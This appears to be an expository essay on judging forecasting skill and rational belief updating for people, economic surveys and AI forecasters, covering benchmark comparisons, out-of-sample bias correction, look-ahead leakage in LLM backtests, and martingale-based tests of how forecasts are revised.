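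In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the top AI systems were likely on par with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. It based this on tests of equal accuracy, which gave one-sided p-values of 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These correspond to gaps of about 0.2 to 1.1 standard errors. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with AI outperforming people, and warned that the rankings could shift as more questions resolved.

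*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites this finding and a result from another Metaculus tournament to support its statement that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance". That may well be true, but the ForecastBench p-values show only that any remaining gap was too small for the test to detect.

### Five hundred forecasters at once

The top scorer among many forecasters is usually less skilled than its score suggests. If all 173 bots in the spring Metaculus tournament had been equally skilled, and luck had moved each one's average score independently with a standard error of 2 points, the winner would have finished about 5 points above average. The actual winner averaged nearly 19 on a scale where the average participant scores about zero, so luck explains only a small part of its lead. Metaculus picked the ten-bot team on one set of questions and tested it against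 the professionals on another, to keep such luck out of the comparison with people.

Dominus tested whether each of the 527 ForecastBench entrants with at least 50 resolved market questions by 11 August 2026 had beaten the market price. To account for the number of tests, Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/527, and counts every result up to that position as a finding. By this standard, 442 forecasters were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

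Without the correction, two forecasters beat the market. Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 on the Brier score (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median forecast beat it by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Dominus calculates that if the 90 forecasters who weren't clearly worse than the market were all exactly as good as it, about two would appear to beat it by chance.

Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values for the superforecasters and Cassi's system are still worth reporting, since other people had named both before the analysis. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark included from the start as its human standard. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it led the same leaderboard in July. The August record still included the questions that had put it in the lead. Both p-values were also calculated as if the questions were independent.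 If the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions came in related pairs with a correlation of 0.3, the 95% interval for their edge would include zero.

The comparison also puts the other 442 at a disadvantage, because participants saw a market price from ten days before their forecasts were due, while the benchmark uses the price on the due date, which reflects later news. On the questions where Dominus could compare the two prices, the older one had a Brier score 0.0076 worse. A forecaster that copied the price it was shown would therefore tend to lose, and with enough questions the loss would be statistically significant. Losing to the market also doesn't show miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster with less information than the market can still score worse.

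Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied to the parity finding in *Not So Fast*. One of its objections is that AI systems may be copying market prices. *Not So Fast* points out that forecasts by one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices, and says nobody has explored whether the top systems forecast independently. Dominus's analysis in August partly answers this. On the benchmark's index, where higher is better, copying the displayed price would earn about 70.9 points, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Cassi's system therefore did more than repeat the displayed price, although it may have looked up a newer one. The superforecasters saw the displayed prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

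Good Judgment also objects that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need little judgement because forecasters can largely answer them from a database. Its other complaint is that the human forecasts date from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute had already listed this as a caveat, and in July it announced a new round of superforecasts for the autumn.

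The old forecasts have already produced one misleading trend. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed and their margin over the market was the same. The index depends on how hard the benchmark's questions are for the market on average, and the newer questions were harder.

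## Could anyone have made a better forecast at the time?

Suppose an evaluator finds that forecasts made between 1980 and 2020 were half a point too high on average. A forecaster in 1995 could have started subtracting half a point if the bias was already clear from the errors up to then, but not if it emerges only from the full forty years of data. This suggests a stricter standard, under which a bias counts as irrational only if correcting for it with the data available at the time would have made later forecasts more accurate.

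Eva and Winkler borrowed this standard from research on stock returns. Economists had found many variables that seemed to predict returns, but in 2007 Welch and Goyal showed that most of this predictability disappeared for an investor who had only past data.

### Correcting the forecasts as they arrive

The procedure starts with a supposed bias, written as a rule for predicting the forecast error from something the forecaster already knew, such as its latest revision. Each quarter, Eva and Winkler estimate the rule from the errors known by then and use it to correct the new forecast:

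corrected forecast = original forecast + estimated slope × latest revision

The next quarter they add the new data and estimate the slope again. The first ten years serve only for training. After that they add up the squared errors of both sets of forecasts and compute

gain = (squared errors of original − squared errors of corrected) / squared errors of original

A gain of 10% means that the correction removed a tenth of the squared error. Because a small gain can be luck, they also generate 10,000 artificial histories in which the errors are unpredictable but overlap in time as the real ones do. The real gain is significant at the 5% level if it is larger than 95% of the gains in the artificial histories.

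They applied this to two surveys of American professionals, one running since 1968 and the other, mostly about interest rates, since 1988. Outcomes are the first published figures, so later revisions to the data don't affect the results. These are some of the gains for forecasts three quarters ahead:

| Forecast | Correcting for revisions, slope from whole record | Correcting for revisions, in real time | Correcting for mean error, in real time |
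|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP deflator) | 3.4% | −2.3% | −41.6% |
| Inflation (consumer prices) | 2.7% | 1.5% | −7.3% |
| Real GDP growth | −0.5% | −11.9% | −4.0% |
| Unemployment | 0.3% | −25.1% | −2.9% |
| Federal funds rate | 21.9% | 20.3% | 6.1% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 2.5% | −0.1% | 29.5% |

Most of the corrections in the upper half would have made the forecasts worse. Correcting for revisions improved the forecasts for only three of the twelve macroeconomic variables, and the improvement for consumer prices came largely in 2021 and 2022. From 2007 to 2020, the same correction would have made the consumer price forecasts less accurate.

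When the pandemic hit, for example, forecasters cut their growth forecasts. The correction was based on earlier data, in which forecasters had under-reacted, so it cut the forecasts further. The economy then recovered faster than even the original forecasts had implied.

### The biases that survived

Interest rates are the main exception. Forecasters repeatedly predicted higher rates than occurred, and subtracting their average past error would have improved the forecasts of all eight yields that Eva and Winkler tested, by 6% to 40%. Forecasters could have made this correction at the time by keeping a record of their own errors.

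The eight results are far from independent, because they all reflect the same long decline in interest rates. The correction failed for all three gaps between yields, such as the ten-year yield minus the two-year yield, and a fall in the general level of rates largely cancels out of these gaps. Eva and Winkler also note that rigid beliefs about the long-run level of rates could explain the bias, as in the simulations by Farmer and colleagues. A rational learner can therefore fail this test too. In Martin and Nagel's theorem, the expected gain from a correction is zero only on average over every possibility the prior allowed, but the test used only one history, in which rates declined for a long time.

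The other bias that could have been corrected at the time is excess dispersion, in which individual forecasters stray too far from the average. Eva and Winkler regressed each forecaster's error on the gap between the average forecast and that person's own, using forecasts from an earlier round that everyone could have seen by then. Forecasters who had been above the average tended to be too high again. Correcting for this improved forecasts of all 23 variables, by 1% to 21%, and the gains built up steadily over the years.

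This is good evidence that the published forecasts could have been improved, but it doesn't necessarily show that the forecasters believed them. One explanation Eva and Winkler mention is that forecasters may exaggerate their differences of opinion because a forecaster who agrees with everyone else attracts no attention. That explanation is less plausible for households, whose inflation forecasts were far more scattered. In the University of Michigan's survey, correcting for dispersion removed 89% of the squared error in individual answers.

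### Does a failed correction clear the forecaster?

An out-of-sample test has less power than an in-sample test if the bias is stable. Suppose the forecasts have a constant bias δ, the errors have a standard deviation σ around it, and an evaluator estimates the bias from n independent past forecasts. The expected squared error of the next forecast is

without correction: σ² + δ²

with correction: σ² + σ²/n

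The correction helps only if the bias is larger than σ/√n, which is the standard error of the estimate. With 40 quarters of data, a real bias smaller than about 0.16 standard deviations isn't worth correcting.

Larger biases can also go undetected. Suppose the bias is 0.3 standard deviations and the record has 80 independent quarters. A 5% test of the mean error over the whole record would detect the bias about 76% of the time. If the evaluator estimates the bias on the first 40 quarters and tests the correction on the last 40, the chance of detecting it falls to about 60%.

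Eva and Winkler accept that their tests have less power when the process is stable, but reply that researchers can rarely be confident that it is. Their own results support this, since most of the in-sample evidence for under-reaction in forecasts of the GDP deflator comes from a short period around 1975, with a little more after 2020. Estimating the slope from only the latest ten years to allow for change didn't help either, because the shorter window made the estimates noisier.

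They also argue that if small samples were the problem, the biases should show up more clearly in individual forecasts, which are much more numerous. Correcting individuals' forecasts for over-reaction to their own revisions gave mixed results, with a 2% gain for GDP growth and an 11% loss for unemployment. This argument is weaker than it looks because everyone forecasting the same quarter shares the same outcome, so the effective sample size grows much more slowly than the number of forecasts.

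A bias can also be real even if correcting for it wouldn't improve later forecasts. If the economists in the Livingston Survey had opposite biases in its two periods, a correction learned in the first would have made the second period's forecasts worse, but that wouldn't make the errors of either period rational. Eva and Winkler decline to give a verdict for or against rational expectations, and present their results as a way to choose which biases deserve more research.

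### A machine that had to earn each disagreement

The corrections above each use one or two clues, whereas a forecaster at the time could have consulted hundreds. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022), in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, therefore gave a machine-learning algorithm a large set of economic data and asked whether it could improve on the surveys:

outcome = a + b × survey forecast + weights × other data + residual

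If the survey forecast already made good use of all the available information, a is 0, b is 1 and all the other weights are 0. Including the survey forecast matters because it may reflect judgement or private information that the machine doesn't otherwise have. The machine could use only what the forecaster could have known by the survey's deadline, so it couldn't use even the average of the other forecasters' current answers. It also had to choose its predictors and the length of its training window before each forecast.

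From 2013 to 2018, the median professional's forecasts were 18% less accurate than the machine's for economic growth and 37% less accurate for inflation. The machine typically gave less weight to the forecasters' judgement and more to public data. It gave no weight to forecast revisions, so there was little sign of the under-reaction that the standard regression detects. The measured biases were smaller than in some earlier studies, whose benchmarks used data from after the forecasts. The machine also failed to predict the 2008 recession, and its errors then were about as large as the professionals', so missing that recession is not clear evidence that a forecaster misused the data.

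In *The Prestakes of Stock Market Investing*, Bianchi, Lee and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to company earnings and share prices. "Prestakes" are predictable mistakes. According to NBER's *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026), they trained the machine on data from 1970 to 2005 and then had it make real-time forecasts through 2023. Its inputs were thousands of data series, along with measures of sentiment from about a million *Wall Street Journal* articles. It could depart from the survey forecast only if doing so had improved accuracy in a validation test on the period just before.

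The machine's forecasts of earnings growth were 63% more accurate than the median analyst's. Its forecasts of share returns over the next year were 26% to 35% more predictive than those from surveys of investors, finance chiefs and professional forecasters. During the financial crisis, the survey forecasts mostly followed recent averages, while the machine's forecasts responded to credit risk, Treasury markets and surprises in Federal Reserve policy. All of these had moved sharply before earnings fell.

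This is the strongest evidence so far that some forecast errors were avoidable. It is especially persuasive because the machine had to repeat the survey's number unless it found a reliable correction. But part of the gain probably required little intelligence. Analysts predicted earnings growth of roughly 10% to 20% through most of the period and were usually too high, so even a crude downward adjustment should have helped. The profits from trading on the machine's forecasts also came mainly from the few turbulent periods in those eighteen years.

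### Was the method available too?

A machine that uses only old data can still benefit from hindsight if its designers chose the method later. The 2025 machine is a type of neural network first described in 1997, so the idea existed in 2005. But few analysts at the time could have trained one on thousands of series and a newspaper archive, and fewer would have had any reason to expect it to work. The machine's designers also knew about the credit crisis that followed when they chose what kind of data to collect.

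Whether a machine forecast beats an analyst's can depend on the choice of method. The University of Georgia's *Can AI beat your analyst?* trained machine-learning models in all 3,024 combinations of the settings it considered, which took about five years of computing time. About 80% of the machine forecasts failed to beat the analysts. The best ones beat them consistently, but an analyst choosing a method at the time would have needed a way to identify those in advance.

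The machine benchmark shows that better forecasts were possible with the information available, but not that a reasonable forecaster would have made them. The evidence of irrationality is stronger where a simple correction also improves the forecasts, as with interest rates. Similarly, when a new language model outperforms an old one on the same questions, the old model may have lacked an ability rather than misused one.

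### Recalibrating an AI forecaster

The equivalent test for an AI system is walk-forward recalibration. An evaluator fits a correction to the system's probabilities on earlier resolved questions, freezes it, and scores it on later ones. A common correction works on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

A value of b below 1 pulls forecasts toward 50%, and a nonzero value of a shifts them all toward yes or no. With a = 0 and b = 0.7, a forecast of 90% becomes 82% and one of 5% becomes 11%. If the corrected probabilities have a clearly better Brier score on the later questions, the system had a bias that somebody could have fixed.

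A correction fixed in June can use only resolved questions whose deadlines had passed by then, and its test should include only forecasts made afterwards. If a single election settles some questions used to make the correction and others used to test it, the test questions aren't really new evidence.

The three models that Spiro tested overestimated the chance of yes by 7 to 14 percentage points on 568 questions. If an evaluator estimated that bias on the first half of the questions and subtracted it from forecasts on the second half, the Brier score would improve by about 0.005 to 0.02, provided the bias persisted. If forecast errors are typically about 0.4, noise in the estimated bias would worsen the score by only about 0.0006, or more if the questions are related. The bigger risk is that the second half contains many more questions that resolve yes, in which case the correction could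 make the forecasts worse even though the models haven't changed.

Recalibration doesn't solve the peso problem either. If it wrongly lowers the 5% bank forecasts toward zero after a year without failures, there is a 36% chance that the next year will also have no failures and the bad correction will pass its test.

### When the model has already seen the answer

Waiting for new questions to resolve is slow, so developers often backtest a model by asking it about past events as if they were still in the future. Backtesting works only if the model has no information from after the supposed forecast date. Access to later information is called look-ahead leakage, and it usually makes the model look better than it is.

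The choice of questions can reveal their answers. Given that the question about a civil war in Sudan had resolved by January 2024, a model can infer that the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in another dataset were trivial for a model to answer given that they had resolved by August 2024.

Search tools can also leak later information, even with a date limit. Paleka's team searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September. One result was dated January but highlighted the prize. Later events can also affect how old pages are ranked. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. Removing every page that mentions later events doesn't fully solve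 the problem. If a page pointed to the wrong outcome and its publisher later updated it, the filter removes the page, including evidence that would have misled the model at the time.

The model's training data is the hardest source to check. Developers publish cutoff dates to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. One version of GPT-4o responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When Paleka's team told it that its cutoff was November rather than October, it gave the correct date, 15 November. That may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reported signs of leakage at the boundary of GPT-5.5's training period. A model's release date is a safer limit, if nobody has since updated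 its instructions or given it a search tool.

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) describes the resulting problem in financial forecasting. Long backtests overlap with the training data, while the clean period after the cutoff is too short for reliable conclusions. The paper proposes estimating what the model remembers about a company and date, then subtracting that influence as the model generates its answer. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) instead tests for memorization, assuming that a model makes confident predictions when it has read about a date's events and should abstain when it hasn't. *DatedGPT* (2026) prevents the problem by training twelve models with different cutoff years. These models are small, however, so a clean backtest of one provides little evidence about a frontier system.

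Leakage can also spoil recalibration. Suppose a model has partly memorized the outcomes of the earlier questions, so events it forecasts at 70% happened 90% of the time. Recalibration will raise its 70% forecasts to 90%. If the outcomes of the later questions didn't leak and 70% was right for them, the correction worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model has an unstable bias, when it has no bias.

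### When the benchmark has seen the answer

Leakage into a benchmark has the opposite effect and makes an honest forecaster look careless. Suppose every event in a set has a 30% chance, and a forecaster gives 30% each time, for an expected Brier score of 0.21. A benchmark that uses leaked outcomes for a third of the events and gives 30% for the rest has an expected score of 0.14. The forecaster appears to have ignored evidence that would have removed a third of its error, but that evidence didn't exist when it made its forecasts.

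*Man versus Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2022) compared stock analysts' earnings forecasts with a machine-learning model's and found the analysts too optimistic on average, especially at long horizons. Trading against the errors the model predicted appeared to earn 1.54% a month beyond the normal reward for risk. *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited* (Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa, 2025) traced that profit to look-ahead bias. With the bias removed, the profit disappeared, and simple linear models forecast as accurately as the machine-learning model. The analysts may still have been biased, but the trading profit is no longer evidence that investors trusted them too much.

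In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built a backtest designed to keep later information from both the model and the benchmark. They saved about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. For each resolved Polymarket question, they set a cutoff no later than the day before the market closed, and the database returned nothing written after it. The human benchmark is the market price at the cutoff, which avoids ForecastBench's problem of comparing a forecaster with a price from a later date. To limit leakage through training data, they used nine open-weight models that predate the test period.

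Searching the archive improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement, from 0.234 to 0.179. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, which only three of the nine models beat without the archive and six beat with it. These are small, older models, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

The gains were concentrated in sports and awards, where people on Reddit discussed relevant facts before the event. On entertainment questions, which were mostly about whether a song would reach number one, searching made forecasts worse overall. Most songs don't reach number one, and a model without the archive usually predicted that they wouldn't, but a model that searched it often mistook fans' enthusiasm for evidence that they would.

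Hindsight still affected the choice of questions. An automated judge that was given the outcomes rated how well the archive supported the side that won, and Ye and colleagues kept only markets with strong evidence. Markets on which Reddit users were confidently wrong were therefore probably less likely to be included, which makes any model that relies on Reddit posts look better than it should.

They also balanced the set to 106 questions that resolved yes and 110 that resolved no, although 83% of the resolved markets in the original pool had resolved no. This stops a model from scoring well by always answering no, but it penalises a model whose forecasts reflect how rarely such markets resolve yes. A forecaster who said 17% every time would score about 0.14 on the original pool. The same forecasts would score 0.35 on the balanced set, which is worse than always saying 50%.

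## Can belief updating be tested without knowing the right probabilities?

Comparing a forecaster with a market price or a rival forecast is only as fair as that benchmark. Evaluators can avoid this problem by checking how the forecaster's own probabilities change over time. A forecaster who says 40% but expects tomorrow's news to raise that probability to 50% should already be at 50%. The next revision should therefore have an expected value of zero, given what the forecaster knows now. This rule is called the martingale property, and an evaluator can test it without knowing the right probability for any question.

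The rule concerns the average revision, not its most likely direction. Suppose a politician will win an election in 100 days unless they make a serious gaffe first, and they have a 50% chance of avoiding one. After each quiet day, the right probability of a win rises slightly, and it will probably rise again the next day. On average, these small rises are balanced by the 0.7% daily chance of a gaffe, which would drop the probability to zero. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) argues that forecasts which climb steadily, for example from 60% to 63%, 69% and 72%, are often rational.

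### Movement and uncertainty

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, built a test from two quantities. Movement is the sum of a forecaster's squared revisions. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If a forecaster moves from p to q, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

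The forecaster already knows p, so 2p − 1 is fixed, and the expected value of p − q is zero by the martingale property. Expected movement therefore equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of news arrives. No uncertainty is left once a question resolves, so the expected total movement is p(1 − p), where p is the starting forecast.

For example, the probability that two fair coins both land heads is 1/4 before the first toss. After that toss it is either 1/2 or 0, a movement of 1/16 either way. If the first coin lands heads, the second toss takes the probability from 1/2 to 1 or 0, which adds 1/4. Total movement is therefore 5/16 half the time and 1/16 half the time, an average of 3/16. The starting uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, which is also 3/16.

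To run the test, an evaluator adds the outcome to the end of each series of forecasts, then checks whether movement minus uncertainty reduction averages zero. The ratio of the two is easier to interpret. A ratio of 1.2 means 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justifies.

Too much movement means that forecasts tend to drift back toward 50%, which happens when a forecaster over-reacts. Suppose the right starting probability is 20%, and the forecaster sees a signal that is correct 80% of the time. Bayes' rule gives 50% after a favourable signal and 6% after an unfavourable one, which average 20% when weighted by how likely each signal is. A forecaster who counts the signal twice moves to 80% or 1.5%, for a weighted average of 27%. Under-reaction, or giving too much weight to an existing belief, has the opposite effect and produces too little movement.

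A forecaster can be well calibrated and still fail this test. For example, an agent without memory might see a new signal every day about an event with a 50% chance of happening. Each signal is right 75% of the time, and the agent reports 75% or 25% based only on the latest one. The event happens 75% of the time when the agent reports 75%, so the agent is perfectly calibrated. But each day after the first adds 0.094 to its expected movement, so ten further days add 0.94, while the starting uncertainty limits the total to 0.25.

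A forecaster can also pass this test without being useful. If it forecasts 30% until the day a question resolves, and such events happen 30% of the time, its movement matches its uncertainty even if it ignored months of news. Augenblick and Rabin see some advantage in this, because a rational forecaster may not have seen the news.

A forecaster's updates on a single question are sometimes enough to reject the hypothesis that it updates rationally. If a rational forecaster starts at 50%, its total movement (the sum of its squared changes in probability) exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time, and simulations suggest that the true 5% threshold is nearer 1.31. An agent that keeps swinging between 30% and 70% reaches 2.69 after about 17 swings. The test doesn't work for forecasts of quantities such as inflation unless the forecaster also states how uncertain it is. An inflation forecast that jumps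 between 1% and 5% could be rational if there is a small chance of far more extreme inflation.

### People, an algorithm and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The ratio was 1.20, and the excess was about four standard errors from zero. Volunteers who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among the more active forecasters. The volunteers were paid for taking part but not for accuracy, so professionals might do better.

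The ratio was 0.931 for a baseball website's estimates of each team's chance of winning, which were updated after every play. The deviation is small, but with 11,753 games it was clearly not due to chance. The algorithm apparently looks up how often teams in similar situations won over the previous ten years or so. If teams have become better at holding a lead since those games, its probabilities will move too little, which could explain the result. The algorithm was still well calibrated.

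Prices on Betfair, a large betting exchange, came closest to balance. Across about 286,000 sporting events the ratio was 1.046, and it fell to 1.012 without the smallest trades, which probably add noise. But errors can cancel out and leave the average ratio near 1, and Augenblick and Rabin mention over-reaction early on and under-reaction later. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) links such differences to the strength of the evidence.

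Some AI forecasters now produce the records required for this test. The agents in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) record a probability at each stage of their research, and their Brier scores generally improved between the first stage and the last on 408 questions. The martingale property implies that the improvement in an agent's average Brier score should equal its average movement. If research lowers the score from 0.20 to 0.15, the squared revisions should add up to about 0.05 per question. If they add up to 0.10, the agent is revising its probabilities more than its research justifies.

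### Do language models cling to their first answer?

One way to judge a language model's revisions is to compare them with people's, as *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) does. But people are an imperfect standard if they move 20% too much. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, instead test the martingale property with a regression:

revision = a + M × starting belief + residual

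The slope M, called the Martingale Score, should be zero. If it is positive, high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If it is negative, beliefs tend to move back toward the middle, which suggests over-reaction.

The experiments used six models, all now several generations old, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The questions came from three domains: forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, then read the reasoning and assigned a probability to each step.

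With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The average score per step was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. At 0.037 per step, two forecasts that start 10 points apart would on average be about 14 points apart after ten steps, whereas a rational reasoner's gap would stay at 10. With debate, 12 of 18 forecasting scores were negative, and none was statistically significant.

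Two findings suggest that the score measures something real. Forecasting setups with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. In the forecasting domain, telling models to argue only for their existing belief also doubled the average score, from 0.031 to 0.062, while telling them they might be wrong lowered it to 0.018. These instructions had no consistent effect in the other two domains.

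The judging method casts some doubt on this, though. The judge, GPT-4o, received all the reasoning steps at once and filled in every probability in a single response. Its instructions were to base each probability on only the current and earlier steps, but it could also see the later ones. Suppose each probability already included a fifth of the revision that followed it. If revisions have a standard deviation of 0.1 and beliefs one of 0.2, a perfectly rational reasoner would score about +0.04, roughly the forecasting average. The judge was also giving its own assessment of each question, so the score may partly reflect how persuasive it found the reasoning.

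In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculated a model's probability for each answer to a multiple-choice question directly from its output, without using a judge. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, answer the same question repeatedly, with its previous answers visible. Those answers contain no new information about the question, so the model's probabilities should stay the same on average. The probabilities instead drifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. The drift shrank when the prompt began with a few answers the model had given independently.

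### How noise makes a rational agent look over-reactive

Even a judge that can't see ahead will make random errors. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that these errors bias both tests toward finding over-reaction.

Suppose a rational agent's true belief is 60%, but the judge happens to rate it at 70%. The next rating will probably be closer to 60%, so the agent will seem to have moved back toward the middle. In general, write each rating as the true belief plus an independent error. The error in the first rating raises the measured starting belief and lowers the measured revision by the same amount. If the errors have variance v and true beliefs have variance V, the covariance between starting belief and revision is −v, and the variance of measured starting beliefs is V + v. The regression therefore gives a rational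 agent a slope of

−v / (V + v)

If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the slope is −0.01/0.05, or −0.2. The errors also increase excess movement, because each measured revision contains the errors of two ratings. They add about 2v per revision, or 0.02 in this example, which is more than the excess of 0.0137 per revision among the geopolitical forecasters.

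Akke and colleagues correct the slope by using the rating before the starting one:

corrected slope = Cov(revision, earlier rating) / Cov(starting rating, earlier rating)

The error in the earlier rating doesn't affect the revision, so the bias disappears. To correct movement, they use the fact that consecutive revisions share a rating. If that rating is too high by chance, the first revision looks too large and the second too small. They estimate the noise from this pattern and subtract it. They checked both corrections on 300 simulated campaigns by a perfectly rational agent with added noise. The corrections changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002 and excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001.

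Independent noise lowers entrenchment scores, so it can't explain the entrenchment that He and colleagues found. Their judge agreed only moderately with other AI judges, with correlations of about 0.75 to 0.78. If that disagreement came from errors that were independent at each step, noise alone would have produced slopes of around −0.2. Either the models were far more entrenched than their scores indicate, or the judge's errors mostly persisted from one step to the next and so cancelled out of the revisions. The second explanation seems more likely because the judge rated all the steps together.

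Removing noise is not always appropriate. Augenblick and Rabin had already derived the 2v effect and calculated that it could explain their forecasters' excess movement only if reports near 50% had random errors with a standard deviation of 13 points, which they consider implausible. They also argue that if people's actual beliefs fluctuate that much at random, it may be right to conclude that those people are not updating rationally.

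The same applies to a language model that forecasts 60% and later 75% from identical evidence. This noise affects anyone who uses the forecasts, and random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 worsen the model's expected Brier score by 0.01. The correction removes this fault along with the judge's errors. To separate the two, an evaluator can have the judge rate the same reasoning several times and, in a separate test, have the model forecast several times from the same evidence.

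### What remained after the correction

Akke and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI on choosing laboratory experiments. For example, a model might have to find the combination of ligand, solvent and temperature that maximizes a chemical reaction's yield. In each of ten rounds, it chose a few combinations and then received their real results from a published dataset. The seven datasets covered proteins, reactions and materials, and the analysis of beliefs used six of them.

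Each model worked with three versions of the prompt. One gave full chemical names, another replaced most names with generic labels but kept some chemical properties, and the last disguised the whole problem with categories such as cars and trees. A judge, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning from each round and estimated the probability the model gave each option of being in the best combination. Beliefs inferred from the experiments the models chose served as a check on these estimates.

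After the correction, the models still over-reacted with every version of the prompt and in every round. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models were reading too much into a handful of results, rather than clinging to what they already knew about chemistry. This doesn't contradict the entrenchment finding, because the models in that study reasoned without receiving new data.

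The correction for movement may subtract too much. If a model over-reacts in one round and reverses itself in the next, its revisions have the same pattern as noise, so the correction removes some of the real over-reaction.

But the correction removes only random errors, and a judge can also exaggerate consistently. If a judge doubled the log-odds of the rational forecaster who starts at 20% and moves to 50% or 6%, it would rate the starting belief at 6% and the later ones at 50% or 0.4%, which average 16%. A rational agent would then seem to drift toward 50%, and correcting for noise would not fix this. The judge's ratings did look overconfident when compared with the best options in each dataset, but Akke and colleagues could not tell whether the judge or the models were responsible.

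Beliefs inferred from the models' actions gave the same result, which supports the finding somewhat. But the choice of experiment is also a questionable measure of belief, because a scientist may test an unpromising option to learn about it, and 92% of the models' reasoning mentioned exploring. A mistaken starting belief could also explain part of the large first revision.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion with an experiment in which the correct update is known. A model received advice of known accuracy, so Bayes' rule could be used to calculate how far its confidence should move. Advice against its first answer moved its confidence 2.58 times that far, compared with 1.095 times for advice that agreed. A model that updates like this will keep getting pulled back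 toward 50% and show too much movement.

### When the rare event is missing

Neither test needs to know the right probability for each question, but both need outcomes to match the starting probabilities on average. A sample affected by the peso problem doesn't meet that condition. If a bank with a 5% chance of failing survives, a correct forecast falls from 5% to 0. Its movement is 0.05², or 0.0025, while the reduction in uncertainty is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. If the bank fails, movement is 0.95², or 0.9025. The average over both outcomes is correct:

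0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475

In a sample without failures, though, the forecaster seems to have moved only about a twentieth as much as it should have. The Martingale Score suggests the opposite. Suppose a system gives several banks between a 2% and 8% chance of failure, and all of them survive. Each revision is then minus the starting forecast, so the slope is −1, which looks like extreme over-reaction. If the movement test shows under-reaction and the slope shows over-reaction in the same record, a missing rare event is a likely explanation.

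Spreading the news over many small revisions makes the movement test worse. If the politician gets through all 100 days without a gaffe, which happens half the time, a correct forecast rises from 50% to 100% in tiny steps. Total movement is about 0.003, compared with an uncertainty reduction of 0.25. Nearly every day shows slightly too little movement, with hardly any variation, so an ordinary significance test will reject the correct forecaster with high confidence.

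Augenblick and Rabin therefore suggest using their test only when total movement is at least 3. With no failures, the forecasts for the twenty banks in the first section have a total of 0.05, so an evaluator following this rule would not test them. For questions that have all resolved, they offer the alternative of requiring the starting uncertainties to add up to at least 3, which takes 64 questions at 5%. The chance that none of the 64 events happens is only 4% if the questions are independent, but it can be far higher if the questions are related.

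Simulation shows that the ratio is unreliable in small samples. If twenty independent banks each have a 5% chance of failing in a year, a perfectly rational system gets a ratio of 0.05 in the 36% of years when no bank fails, exactly 1 in the 38% of years when one fails, and 1.9 or more in the rest.

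## Can a mistaken starting belief be told apart from bad updating?

A forecaster that starts with the wrong probability can fail the movement test and the Martingale Score even if it interprets all the news correctly. Augenblick and Rabin point out that its forecasts will tend to drift toward those of a forecaster that started with the right probability.

In the 1990s, Bossaerts found a way to check updating that works whatever probability the forecaster started from.

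### Efficiently learning markets

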